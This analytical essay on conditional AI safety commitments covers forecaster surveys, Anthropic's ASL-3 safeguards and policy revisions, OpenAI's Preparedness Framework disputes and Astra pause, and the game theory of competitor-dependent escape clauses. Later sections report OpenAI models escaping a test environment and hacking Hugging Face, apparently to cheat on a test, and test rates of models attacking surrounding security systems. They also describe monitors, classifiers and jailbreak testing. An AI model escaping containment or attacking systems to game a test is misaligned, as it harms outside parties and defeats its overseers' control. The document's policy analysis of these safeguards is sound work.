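METR, one of the organisations that design the tests, noted that people still disagreed significantly about what measurements of AI's research abilities would imply (METR, 2025). It therefore ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, asking 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what they would expect to happen to society if AI systems achieved various hypothetical results.

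The institute's earlier, more ambitious study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), was an "adversarial collaboration" in which 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI were asked to work out why. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts in the field. The concerned group had eleven experts, whom the researchers found through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and through the effective altruism community.

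The participants spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 forecasting the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. They read, wrote forecasts and argued, online and by video. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25 percent to 20 percent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of the public and political attention that followed the release of GPT-4, so the sceptics' arguments may not have caused the fall. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each side could summarise the other's case well.

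The two groups also agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive this century. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance, and the median concerned participant an 88 percent chance, that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. But their estimates of the risk of catastrophe differed by a factor of about 200.

Some of the dispute was still about dates. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, at 40 and 30 percent respectively. Many of the sceptics therefore thought AI could do terrible harm, but much later. A trigger that fires in 2027 doesn't refute someone who expects the main danger to come centuries afterwards.

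### What a dangerous test result would do

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their estimates. They spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others. The most promising question, which was very like a trigger, was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise effective strategies for replicating themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild".

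| | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators reach this conclusion by 2030 | 1% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 if they do | 1% | 25% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 if they don't | 0.1% | 22.8% |

Rosenberg and colleagues checked all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. For 49 of them, answering this question would reduce their disagreement the most, on average. But that reduction came mainly from the case where the evaluators find nothing and the concerned participants become less concerned.

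In the pair with the median result, a sceptic with the pseudonym Blake started at 0.2 percent and a concerned participant, Yael, at 22.9 percent. If the evaluators found nothing, the gap would shrink from 22.7 percentage points to 19.2. If they found the capabilities, it would widen to 30.3, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake's estimate would hardly change. Averaging over both cases, the researchers expected the answer to remove about 5 percent of the disagreement.

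A conditional commitment has to work when the evaluators find the capabilities, which makes that case more important than the average. In that case, Blake and Yael end up further apart than when they started.

The median among concerned participants stayed at 25 percent because they didn't all react like Yael. Some would worry more because dangerous AI had come sooner than they expected, while others would worry less because finding dangerous abilities by 2030 would mean evaluators were doing their job well.

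The study also suggests how people might argue over a fired trigger. Participants may have imagined different events when they read the same question. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous might picture a model resisting a powerful government that wants to turn it off, while someone who doesn't might picture a harmless incident that meets the criteria only on a technicality. One sceptic, James, said models might have the three abilities in a very weak form ("Yes, but only barely") and that the finding would lead people to step up their protective work anyway.

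### The case that visible capability persuades

The 5 percent figure may make sceptics look harder to persuade than they are. A forecaster's present estimate should equal the average of her possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is. So someone who puts catastrophe at 0.1 percent can't consistently see more than a 10 percent chance of later putting it above 1 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly argues that if the two sides could expect one question to settle a large disagreement, they would probably disagree less already.

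If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise tenfold but remain 24 percentage points below the median concerned participant's. The two could still want the same safeguards without agreeing about the risk. One sceptic wrote that a 1 percent chance and a 25 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying should lead to the same policy, because both were "too damn high".

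In the worked example, the harm sceptic's B is 40 and his exit cost is 50. If compliance costs 100, he needs little persuading, because he will comply once B reaches 50. If compliance costs 300, B would have to reach 250.

As a rough simplification, suppose the harm sceptic's B rises in proportion to his estimate of the risk. If his estimate rose tenfold, like the median sceptic's, B would reach 400 and he would want the safeguards even at the higher cost. If it rose by only a tenth, as Blake's would (from 0.20 to 0.22 percent), B would reach 44 and he would still leave, even at the lower cost. Two people whom a survey would count as sceptics could therefore do opposite things when the trigger fires.

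A perfectly consistent signer would already have allowed for this, because B is supposed to be the value of the safeguards in the world where the trigger fires. But people may not think hard about an event they consider very unlikely. When the sceptics answered nearly the same question about dangerous abilities in a ten-minute forecast, their median answer rose only to 0.25 percent, compared with 1 percent in the hour-long version. A real test result might make them think harder still.

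A finding about AI abilities moved the sceptics' risk estimates nearly as much as deaths would. If AI systems killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, the median sceptic would put the risk at 1.3 percent. The researchers concluded that sceptics generally distrusted long theoretical arguments but would respond to demonstrations of dangerous abilities. This is the study's best evidence for the hope behind conditional commitments.

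These were still predictions about how people would react. A study from the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), which surveyed 46 biosecurity experts and 22 leading forecasters, comes closer to a real case. Most of the experts had expected AI to reach a critical threshold no earlier than 2030, but it did so in early 2025. Participants estimated that recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. Many of the experts resemble the timing sceptic, since they were wrong about the date but took the capability seriously. They also specialise in biological danger and don't have to give up any income to protect against it.

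Other forecasters made similar mistakes about dates. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 short-term questions from an earlier tournament and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both had underestimated AI progress. Neither group could therefore use its record to win the argument about long-term risk. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* leaves open whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have systematically different views about existential risk.

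Newer surveys show people raising their estimates of how much AI will matter. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from nine months earlier about AI's likely impact by 2040, on a scale where electricity rates 8 and agriculture 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. In the same 2026 survey, 69.8 percent of superforecasters and 57.5 percent of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. People can evidently come to expect more impact from AI without deciding that it will do more harm than good.

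They can also expect good results overall and still see serious danger. A few weeks later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70 percent and the median expert said 62 percent, so most informed optimists probably don't dismiss the harm entirely. However, the forecasters mostly had in mind cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure, and mentioned deliberate weaponisation less often, so someone could share their forecast and still object to an expensive safeguard against biological weapons.

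Forecasters in the same survey drew opposite conclusions from Anthropic's voluntary decision to withhold its Mythos model. The institute asked them when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict a model's release on safety grounds. Those who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's decision as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived, while those who expected a later one argued that voluntary restraint by companies makes government action less necessary.

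Sceptics may also care who is persuaded first. In the 2024 study, the most informative question for the sceptical group was whether superforecasters would come to put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 5 percent or more. If they did, the median sceptic's estimate would move to 1 percent, the same level as after a dangerous test result. If several leading alignment researchers halved their own estimates of catastrophe, the median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change, while the median concerned participant's would drop to 6 percent. A harm sceptic who won't accept a pessimist's reading of a fired trigger might accept the same reading from another sceptic.

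## Thresholds crossed in 2025 and 2026 and the safeguards that followed

Real triggers began to fire in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards. OpenAI began applying stricter safeguards in biology that July and in cybersecurity the following February. Both companies could still release their models under these safeguards, so even someone sceptical of the harms might have accepted them. A harder test came in August 2026, when an OpenAI model approached a level at which the company had promised to halt development.

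### Anthropic activates ASL-3

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to show that each new model was far enough below the policy's thresholds, or else act as though the model had crossed them. The relevant threshold for Opus 4 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

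ASL-3 had a deployment standard and a security standard. The deployment standard required that attackers with realistic resources be highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help from the model. The security standard dealt with theft of the model's weights by groups such as criminals, terrorists and corporate spies.

If the safeguards were late, the policy allowed Anthropic to use quicker substitutes that gave the same assurance, such as switching to a weaker model for risky subjects. Staff were to prefer the adequate substitute that changed customers' experience least. If the substitutes failed too, Anthropic had to withdraw the model or delete the weights, which it predicted would rarely be necessary. It also had to pause training of any model at least as capable until it met the security standard.

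Anthropic avoided all this by starting early, publishing a plan for its misuse safeguards in October 2024. Classifiers, AI models trained to spot dangerous material, would check each request and answer in real time, updating their score as the answer appeared. In a slower check, a cheap model would scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Staff would also look for new jailbreaks, partly by paying outsiders to report them, and retrain the classifiers to catch them. Vetted partners with a good reason could get looser safeguards.

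Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company prepared these protections for future models, since its previous one, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them. Anthropic hadn't determined whether Opus 4 needed them when it released the model, so it activated them as a precaution. The biology evidence was still unclear months later.

### What the policy made Anthropic do

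Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy, believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without a policy very much like this one. Researchers gave priority to the classifiers largely because of the policy. Engineers also had to build them into the company's products and keep them running cheaply. Other staff had to handle complaints about wrongly blocked requests, decide which customers deserved exemptions, and get partners who offered the models on other platforms to follow the same rules.

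These people had different managers and priorities, and they didn't all agree about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks they worked together because the company had publicly declared the goal and an official was responsible for meeting it. His account is good evidence that a conditional promise can produce safeguards, although he helped invent such promises. He is much less sure that the result was worth the effort, and concedes that the researchers might have done something more useful.

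Karnofsky has more doubts about the security work. The policy led Anthropic to build up its security capacity faster, which he thinks was good. But much of the effort went into protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems. Weights are very large files, so these limits make them slow to steal. He considers this a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would protect against a wider range of attacks.

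He also thinks that, even without these limits, Anthropic probably meets the less demanding reading of the security standard, which leaves out sophisticated insiders. If he is right, Anthropic did more in response to its commitment than the commitment formally required.

### The footnote Anthropic changed first

Anthropic adopted that less demanding reading on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, by changing a footnote about employees who might steal the weights. The earlier wording comes from version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which had been in force for six weeks.

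| | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the controls must reduce | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Insiders the standard leaves out | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders |

Version 2.2 defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. All other insiders are basic. By excluding sophisticated insiders, the standard no longer required protection against the employees best placed to steal a model, even if they were acting alone.

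In the policy's changelog, Anthropic argues that the biological danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a widely effective jailbreak than through theft. It adds that few employees could steal a model, so they have little effect on the risk. This is a good reason to put the classifiers first, but a less convincing one for leaving those employees out, because a single thief who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model.

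Anthropic kept the classifiers, which affected customers every day and which a harm sceptic trying to escape the deal would probably have targeted. It instead narrowed a requirement that Karnofsky thought unrealistic on its strictest reading, so the change looks at least partly like a correction. But the timing raises doubts about that explanation. The old wording, "most insider risk", was vague enough that Anthropic might have met it, and the amendment removed the need to establish whether it did.

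Anthropic had also dropped a promise in its 2023 policy to define ASL-4, the next set of safeguards, by the time it reached ASL-3. The changelog for March 2025 records that it had given up a commitment to define the next level's tests in advance, because thresholds didn't fall naturally into levels. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that when a journalist asked about the missing definition, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. A pessimist had more reason to mind this than the footnote, because the expensive requirements would begin at ASL-4 and the company could now reach ASL-3 without saying what they were.

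### OpenAI's "High" models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous capability. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and models at the Critical level also need them during development. This version dates from April 2025, three months before OpenAI first applied the High safeguards.

OpenAI's original 2023 framework scored the risk that remained after safeguards. The company could release a model only if that score was "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if the score was "high" or below. Under the 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told followers that the company was quietly reducing its commitments by no longer requiring safety tests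 of fine-tuned models (those given extra training for a particular use). He was still glad overall to see an update (Fortune, 2025).

In July 2025, OpenAI applied the High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. It did so as a precaution, much as Anthropic had. By February 2026, it was applying the same safeguards to other models in its GPT-5 family as a normal part of a release.

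Cybersecurity came next. In November 2025, OpenAI judged that its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short of High but expected a model to cross the line soon. GPT-5.3-Codex followed in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes three tests:

- professional hacking puzzles, which measure skill at finding and exploiting flaws;
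- attacks on real web applications with known weaknesses, which measure consistency;
- simulated networks, where the model has to carry out an attack from beginning to end.

Earlier models had failed at least one of the three tests. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, wasn't consistent enough, though it scored 87 percent on the web applications, close to GPT-5.3-Codex's 90 percent. OpenAI did not think that passing all three tests proved a model was High, since the simulated networks had no active defenders. But it could no longer rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex was High, so it applied the safeguards.

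These safeguards cost OpenAI some early business, but it still launched the model. Paying ChatGPT users got it immediately, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI held back full API access, which lets other software run the model automatically and at scale, and limited the riskiest uses to vetted security professionals.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The group argued that a model rated High for cyber capability also needed safeguards against the model misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put these in place. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large AI companies to follow their published frameworks,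 so OpenAI could face millions of dollars in fines if the accusation was right.

OpenAI replied that the model needed these extra safeguards only if it also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to operate independently over long periods. The company said its tests and experts had found no such ability. But it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

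The framework lists risks and required safeguards in separate columns of a table. For High cyber capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, before "large-scale internal deployment", and doesn't mention autonomy. The phrase OpenAI relied on, "in conjunction with", is in the risk column, which describes how a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might get around the company's own controls.

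The plain reading favours the Midas Project, at least for OpenAI's own large-scale use of the model. OpenAI's reading also has some support, because the safeguards seem intended for that particular risk, and another table in the framework calls for a misalignment report when a model with long-range autonomy also has a High capability. The ambiguity predates the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis from April 2025, listed the misalignment safeguards as required for High cyber models but added "probably".

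OpenAI could have settled the question during those ten months, but it published its interpretation in the same report that announced the model. Anthropic had at least published its footnote before its model's release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that OpenAI had neither admitted departing from its plan nor updated it before the release.

California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. In July 2026, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for internal use.

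### Warnings below the threshold

Google DeepMind's framework sets alert thresholds somewhat below its critical capability levels, so that an alert leaves time to prepare. In 2025, the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, and later that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It didn't conclude that either model had reached the critical level. It responded to the cyber alert by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards, and it released both models.

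Optimists have little reason to object to an alert like this, and it is more useful to pessimists, provided the company finishes preparing before a model crosses the real threshold.

Anthropic's policy also set a threshold for AI research. Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold, but said that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed it was getting harder and more subjective. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

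### A restriction no threshold required

Anthropic made its most restrictive release in April 2026. It gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. Those organisations could use the model to secure their own software.

No pre-set threshold appears to have required this. Version 2.2 of the policy had thresholds for weapons and AI research but set none for cyberattacks, partly because the same skills help defenders. It committed Anthropic only to keep assessing the risk and to consider measures such as tiered access. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026. Its public log of policy changes through July lists revised thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automated AI research, but no new one for cyberattacks.

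A company that already wants a safeguard can adopt it without a trigger. Anthropic gave up more in immediate sales with this voluntary restriction than it had at the ASL-3 threshold, when it released its new model on the day the safeguards took effect. But other signers can't count on a voluntary restriction, and Anthropic was free to decide when this one ended. In June it released a safer version of the model. An Anthropic executive called that release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

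### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity is much higher than its High level. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

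On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model. It had reached that conclusion the night before. It imposed stricter security controls and paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet them.

OpenAI was already slowing down for another reason. In July, two of its models had escaped a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on a test. Astra wasn't involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) describe several pauses with different causes.

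| What OpenAI paused | How long | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Model runs in research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Until each workload had passed a review | Hugging Face attack |
| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Hugging Face attack |
| Astra work that missed the new security controls | From 7 August, with many workloads still paused on 18 August | Possible Critical capability |
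| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements after both events |

OpenAI has paused some of its work because of a threshold. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. The pause on Astra work is the one most clearly tied to the threshold, because it began as soon as OpenAI accepted that the model might be Critical. The better-known two-week pause followed the attack, and OpenAI might well have taken it without any framework.

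Whether OpenAI kept its promise is less clear. It continued Astra work that met the new controls, so the halt was not complete. If those controls count as the safeguards it had to specify, it was free to continue. But the published framework still had no Critical standard, and OpenAI was only rewriting it on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The framework's introduction is also less strict than its table, and requires only safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. A pessimist could fairly call this compliance with a lowered standard, although OpenAI did stop valuable work.

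OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Automated monitors now checked Astra whenever it used tools. Staff were supposed to pause the activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

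By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. In expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on the computer running the browser. OpenAI also judged the safeguards good enough to release the model. Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests in jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests designed to tempt each model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to 56 percent of the time and Astra never did.

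OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers the most advanced cyber capabilities at first. The company also warned that its safeguards might slow or stop ordinary customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Meanwhile, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before, by requiring stronger security and the monitoring of models during development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. Kimura thought the rules might be needed but would also burden smaller competitors. A developer that is already paying for a safeguard has a commercial reason to want its rivals to pay for it too, so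 it shares an interest with the pessimist.

In the earlier worked example, filters and security made up 20 of the 100 units of compliance cost, and delay made up the other 80. Companies have mostly been willing to adopt the filters and security. OpenAI also accepted some delay in August 2026, but only for a matter of weeks, and just after its own models had attacked another company. An attack like that could lead even someone sceptical about harm to value safeguards more, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay OpenAI would have accepted because of a test result alone.

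## Escape clauses that depend on competitors

When OpenAI paused work on Astra, its framework did not require its rivals to pause too. A company that keeps a conditional commitment may lose customers, and perhaps its technical lead, to one that made no such promise. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore added escape clauses that made their promises depend on competitors' actions as well as on a model's capabilities.

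### Four versions of the clause

METR suggested such a clause in 2023 because it worried that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones raced ahead. Anthropic had included a narrower one in its first policy a week earlier. In the table, "scaling" means making models more capable.

| Text | When the company may relax its restrictions | What it must do then |
|---|---|---|
| METR's model clause, September 2023 | Other developers' scaling poses unacceptably high risks, and the company has exhausted other ways of preventing them | Tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its own scaling is no longer safe |
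| Anthropic's first policy, September 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent | Consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible |
| Anthropic's second policy, in its May 2025 wording | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this seriously endangers the world | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and press the US government to regulate |
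| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | It has rigorously confirmed that another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, and relaxing its own would not meaningfully raise the overall risk | Announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's |

METR's version discourages leaving by requiring the company to admit that AI systems, including its own, pose an immediate risk of catastrophe. In the earlier worked example, the harm sceptic left because complying would have meant a net loss of 60 and leaving a loss of only 50. If this admission cost him another 20 in lawsuits and lost customers, he would stay. He would also struggle to make it honestly, since he doesn't believe the danger is that great. He would probably find it easier to deny that his model had crossed the threshold.

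Karnofsky, who helped METR with its proposal, now thinks the clause depended on capability tests being more conclusive than they are. It was written for a company that crosses a single threshold and can then convince the world that its systems are dangerous. Anthropic has instead spent a long time unsure whether its models pose a serious risk of helping someone make biological weapons. A company in that position can't truthfully make METR's declaration, even if it can no longer promise that its models are safe.

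Under Anthropic's first policy, an ordinary competitor's poor safeguards would not have excused Anthropic from its own commitments. A footnote said that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

In the second policy, Anthropic accepted much of the reasoning rejected in the footnote. It argued that if a rival was already endangering the world, Anthropic would add little to the risk, so it might lower its requirements. The rival no longer had to be a "clearly bad actor", and Anthropic no longer had to consult a government first. Anthropic could also act on a forecast that a rival was about to cross a threshold, and it set no lower limit on its own safeguards.

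OpenAI's clause has stricter conditions, but it also covers a rival that has developed a high-risk system without releasing it. OpenAI's announcement of the framework described a rival that "releases" such a system. Outsiders would find it much harder to check a claim about an unreleased model.

OpenAI's clause also sets a lower limit, but that limit depends on the least careful rival. Suppose OpenAI requires safeguards of strength 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards of strength 2. OpenAI could drop to 3 and still be more protective, provided it judged that this added little to the overall risk. Fortune reported criticism of the clause soon after its publication. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi wrote that "reality does not grade on a curve", a fair objection to any standard that moves with the competition.

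OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors, whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's careless release could therefore affect an ordinary safety decision, and OpenAI would not have to announce that it had adjusted its requirements.

### Anthropic reverses the condition

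In version 3 of its policy, from February 2026, Anthropic replaced the escape clause with an appendix about competitors. It applies to "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
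- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument of its own. It will then wait until its protection is at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic's new policy reverses the starting point, as GovAI points out. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with demanding safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. Now it begins with less demanding safeguards and promises to go further only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

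In a close race with one careless competitor, neither promise applies. The first promise also has a time limit, because delaying uses up the lead that justifies it. If Anthropic were six months ahead and its rivals kept up their pace, it would have to wait only about six months, even if it had not solved the safety problem.

The appendix also says that Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost, but won't necessarily delay a model to do this. Karnofsky considers the appendix mainly a signal of Anthropic's intentions, with fairly small benefits and drawbacks. By July 2026, the policy was at version 3.4 and still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

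The burden of proof matters a great deal because companies know little about each other's unreleased models or internal security. OpenAI must keep its safeguards in place while it is uncertain, because its clause requires it to confirm that a rival has gone ahead without them. Anthropic's appendix requires a delay only if the company has good evidence about its rivals, so it can proceed when it is uncertain.

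### One exit among five companies

Suppose that five companies make the same promise, and each has an 80 percent chance of keeping it when the trigger fires. On average, four will comply. If they decide independently, the chance that all five comply is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

With unconditional promises, the other companies stay bound when one leaves, and there is a 74 percent chance that at least four of the five comply. But suppose each promise has a clause that frees a company as soon as any other leaves, and every company leaves once it can. Then either all five comply or none do, and the average number that comply falls from 4 to about 1.6. This is the worst case, since some companies might stay even when the clause lets them leave.

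Adding companies makes full compliance less likely. If each of the twelve companies that had published frameworks had the same 80 percent chance of complying, the chance that all of them would comply would be about 7 percent. For five companies to have an 80 percent chance of full compliance, each would need about a 96 percent chance of complying.

Companies probably don't decide independently, though. A serious accident or government pressure could lead them all to comply, and a change in political mood could lead them all to leave. In the table, each company's chance of complying stays at 80 percent, and only the relationship between their decisions changes.

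| How the companies decide | Chance that all five comply | Average compliers without the clause | Average compliers if everyone uses the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 33% | 4 | 1.6 |
| Half the time as a group, otherwise independently | 56% | 4 | 2.8 |
| Always as a group | 80% | 4 | 4 |
| Exactly one, chosen at random, always leaves | 0% | 4 | 0 |

If the companies always act together, the clause makes no difference, because no company ever leaves alone. But acting together raises the chance that nobody complies to 20 percent, compared with about 0.03 percent if five companies with unconditional promises decide independently.

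The last row describes a market where a company profits more from breaking its commitment when most others keep theirs. Each company still looks 80 percent reliable, but the escape clause guarantees that the agreement collapses. This could happen if a trailing company saw its rivals' pause as a chance to catch up.

The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's promise to delay if all its competitors are careful. Suppose it has four relevant competitors and each independently has an 80 percent chance of adopting strong safeguards. The chance that all four do so is 41 percent. Anthropic also needs strong evidence that they have. If it has a 70 percent chance of getting that evidence for each careful competitor, again independently, the chance that the promise takes effect falls to about 10 percent.

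### The argument against pausing alone

The case for these clauses starts with the combined risk that society faces from all developers. Anthropic argued in 2026 that if one company paused while the others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research and contribute to the public good.

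Karnofsky adds a political argument. He thought that a company that paused alone in early 2026 to raise the alarm would look deluded, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He also thinks a company has more credibility when it calls for a general slowdown from a winning position, much as the stronger player in a game is better placed to offer a draw.

GovAI sees more value in a lone pause, because it would credibly signal that the company took the risks seriously and could spur others to deal with the collective problem. The disagreement depends partly on how people would interpret the evidence behind the pause. If tests had shown a clear danger, the pause might persuade a government to act, but if they had left it unclear whether the model was dangerous, competitors could easily dismiss the pause as an overreaction. Karnofsky accepts that pausing alone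 might be right in some future circumstances, but he doesn't think a company can specify them well enough in advance to bind itself.

Pausing alone may sometimes be a mistake, but a clause that each company can invoke on its own judgement is a poor way to prevent it. A company will most want to use the clause when its model is valuable and its rivals are close behind, which is also when the pessimist most needs it to keep its promise. GovAI warns that a company relying on the old Anthropic clause would have an incentive to argue that it was adding little risk, even if it was adding a lot.

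Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose each company's unprotected model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. The second company to drop its safeguards can say it is adding only one point to a risk that already exists, and so can the third, fourth and fifth. Each might honestly consider its contribution small, but together these four raise the risk from one percent to five. A government that assessed all five decisions together would see the whole increase, which is one reason to prefer a law that binds every company.

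### The dispute over the prisoner's dilemma

People often describe competition between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would rather cooperate together than defect together. Suppose two companies rank the possible outcomes from 4, the best, down to 1:

| Outcome for the company | Prisoner's dilemma | A company that doesn't want a pause |
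|---|---|---|
| It races while the other pauses | 4 | 4 |
| Both pause | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 3 |
| It pauses while the other races | 1 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, both companies race and get their third-best outcome, although pausing together would have given both their second-best. If each could verify the other's actions and hold it to a deal, both would benefit from promising to pause only if the other did.

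Karnofsky denies that AI companies were in this situation in early 2026. He says that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a lone pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. A player in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome the chance to race alone, so his claim depends on whether these companies would rather everyone paused or everyone raced. Karnofsky also says he doesn't think of the race as a coordination problem, which suggests he thinks some of them would rather everyone raced.

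If he is right, those companies are in the last column of the table. They would turn down a joint pause even with a guarantee that their rivals would keep to it. The harm sceptic probably fits this column. The timing sceptic might prefer a joint pause but still be tempted to continue while others pause, as in a prisoner's dilemma. An escape clause can reassure the timing sceptic that he won't have to pause alone, but it can't make the harm sceptic want to pause, and the harm sceptic's refusal would free everyone else to leave.

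Karnofsky led the work on version 3, but his view is hard to reconcile with its text. Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem", a term that usually describes a group whose members would all benefit from joint restraint but are each tempted to leave it to the others. GovAI agrees that the problem is real. Better ways to verify each other's safeguards might be enough to secure joint restraint if all the leading companies want it, but otherwise someone would have to persuade or compel those that don't.

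Karnofsky acknowledges that the situation could change, and says he wouldn't want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked like a real alternative.

### No company appears to have invoked a clause

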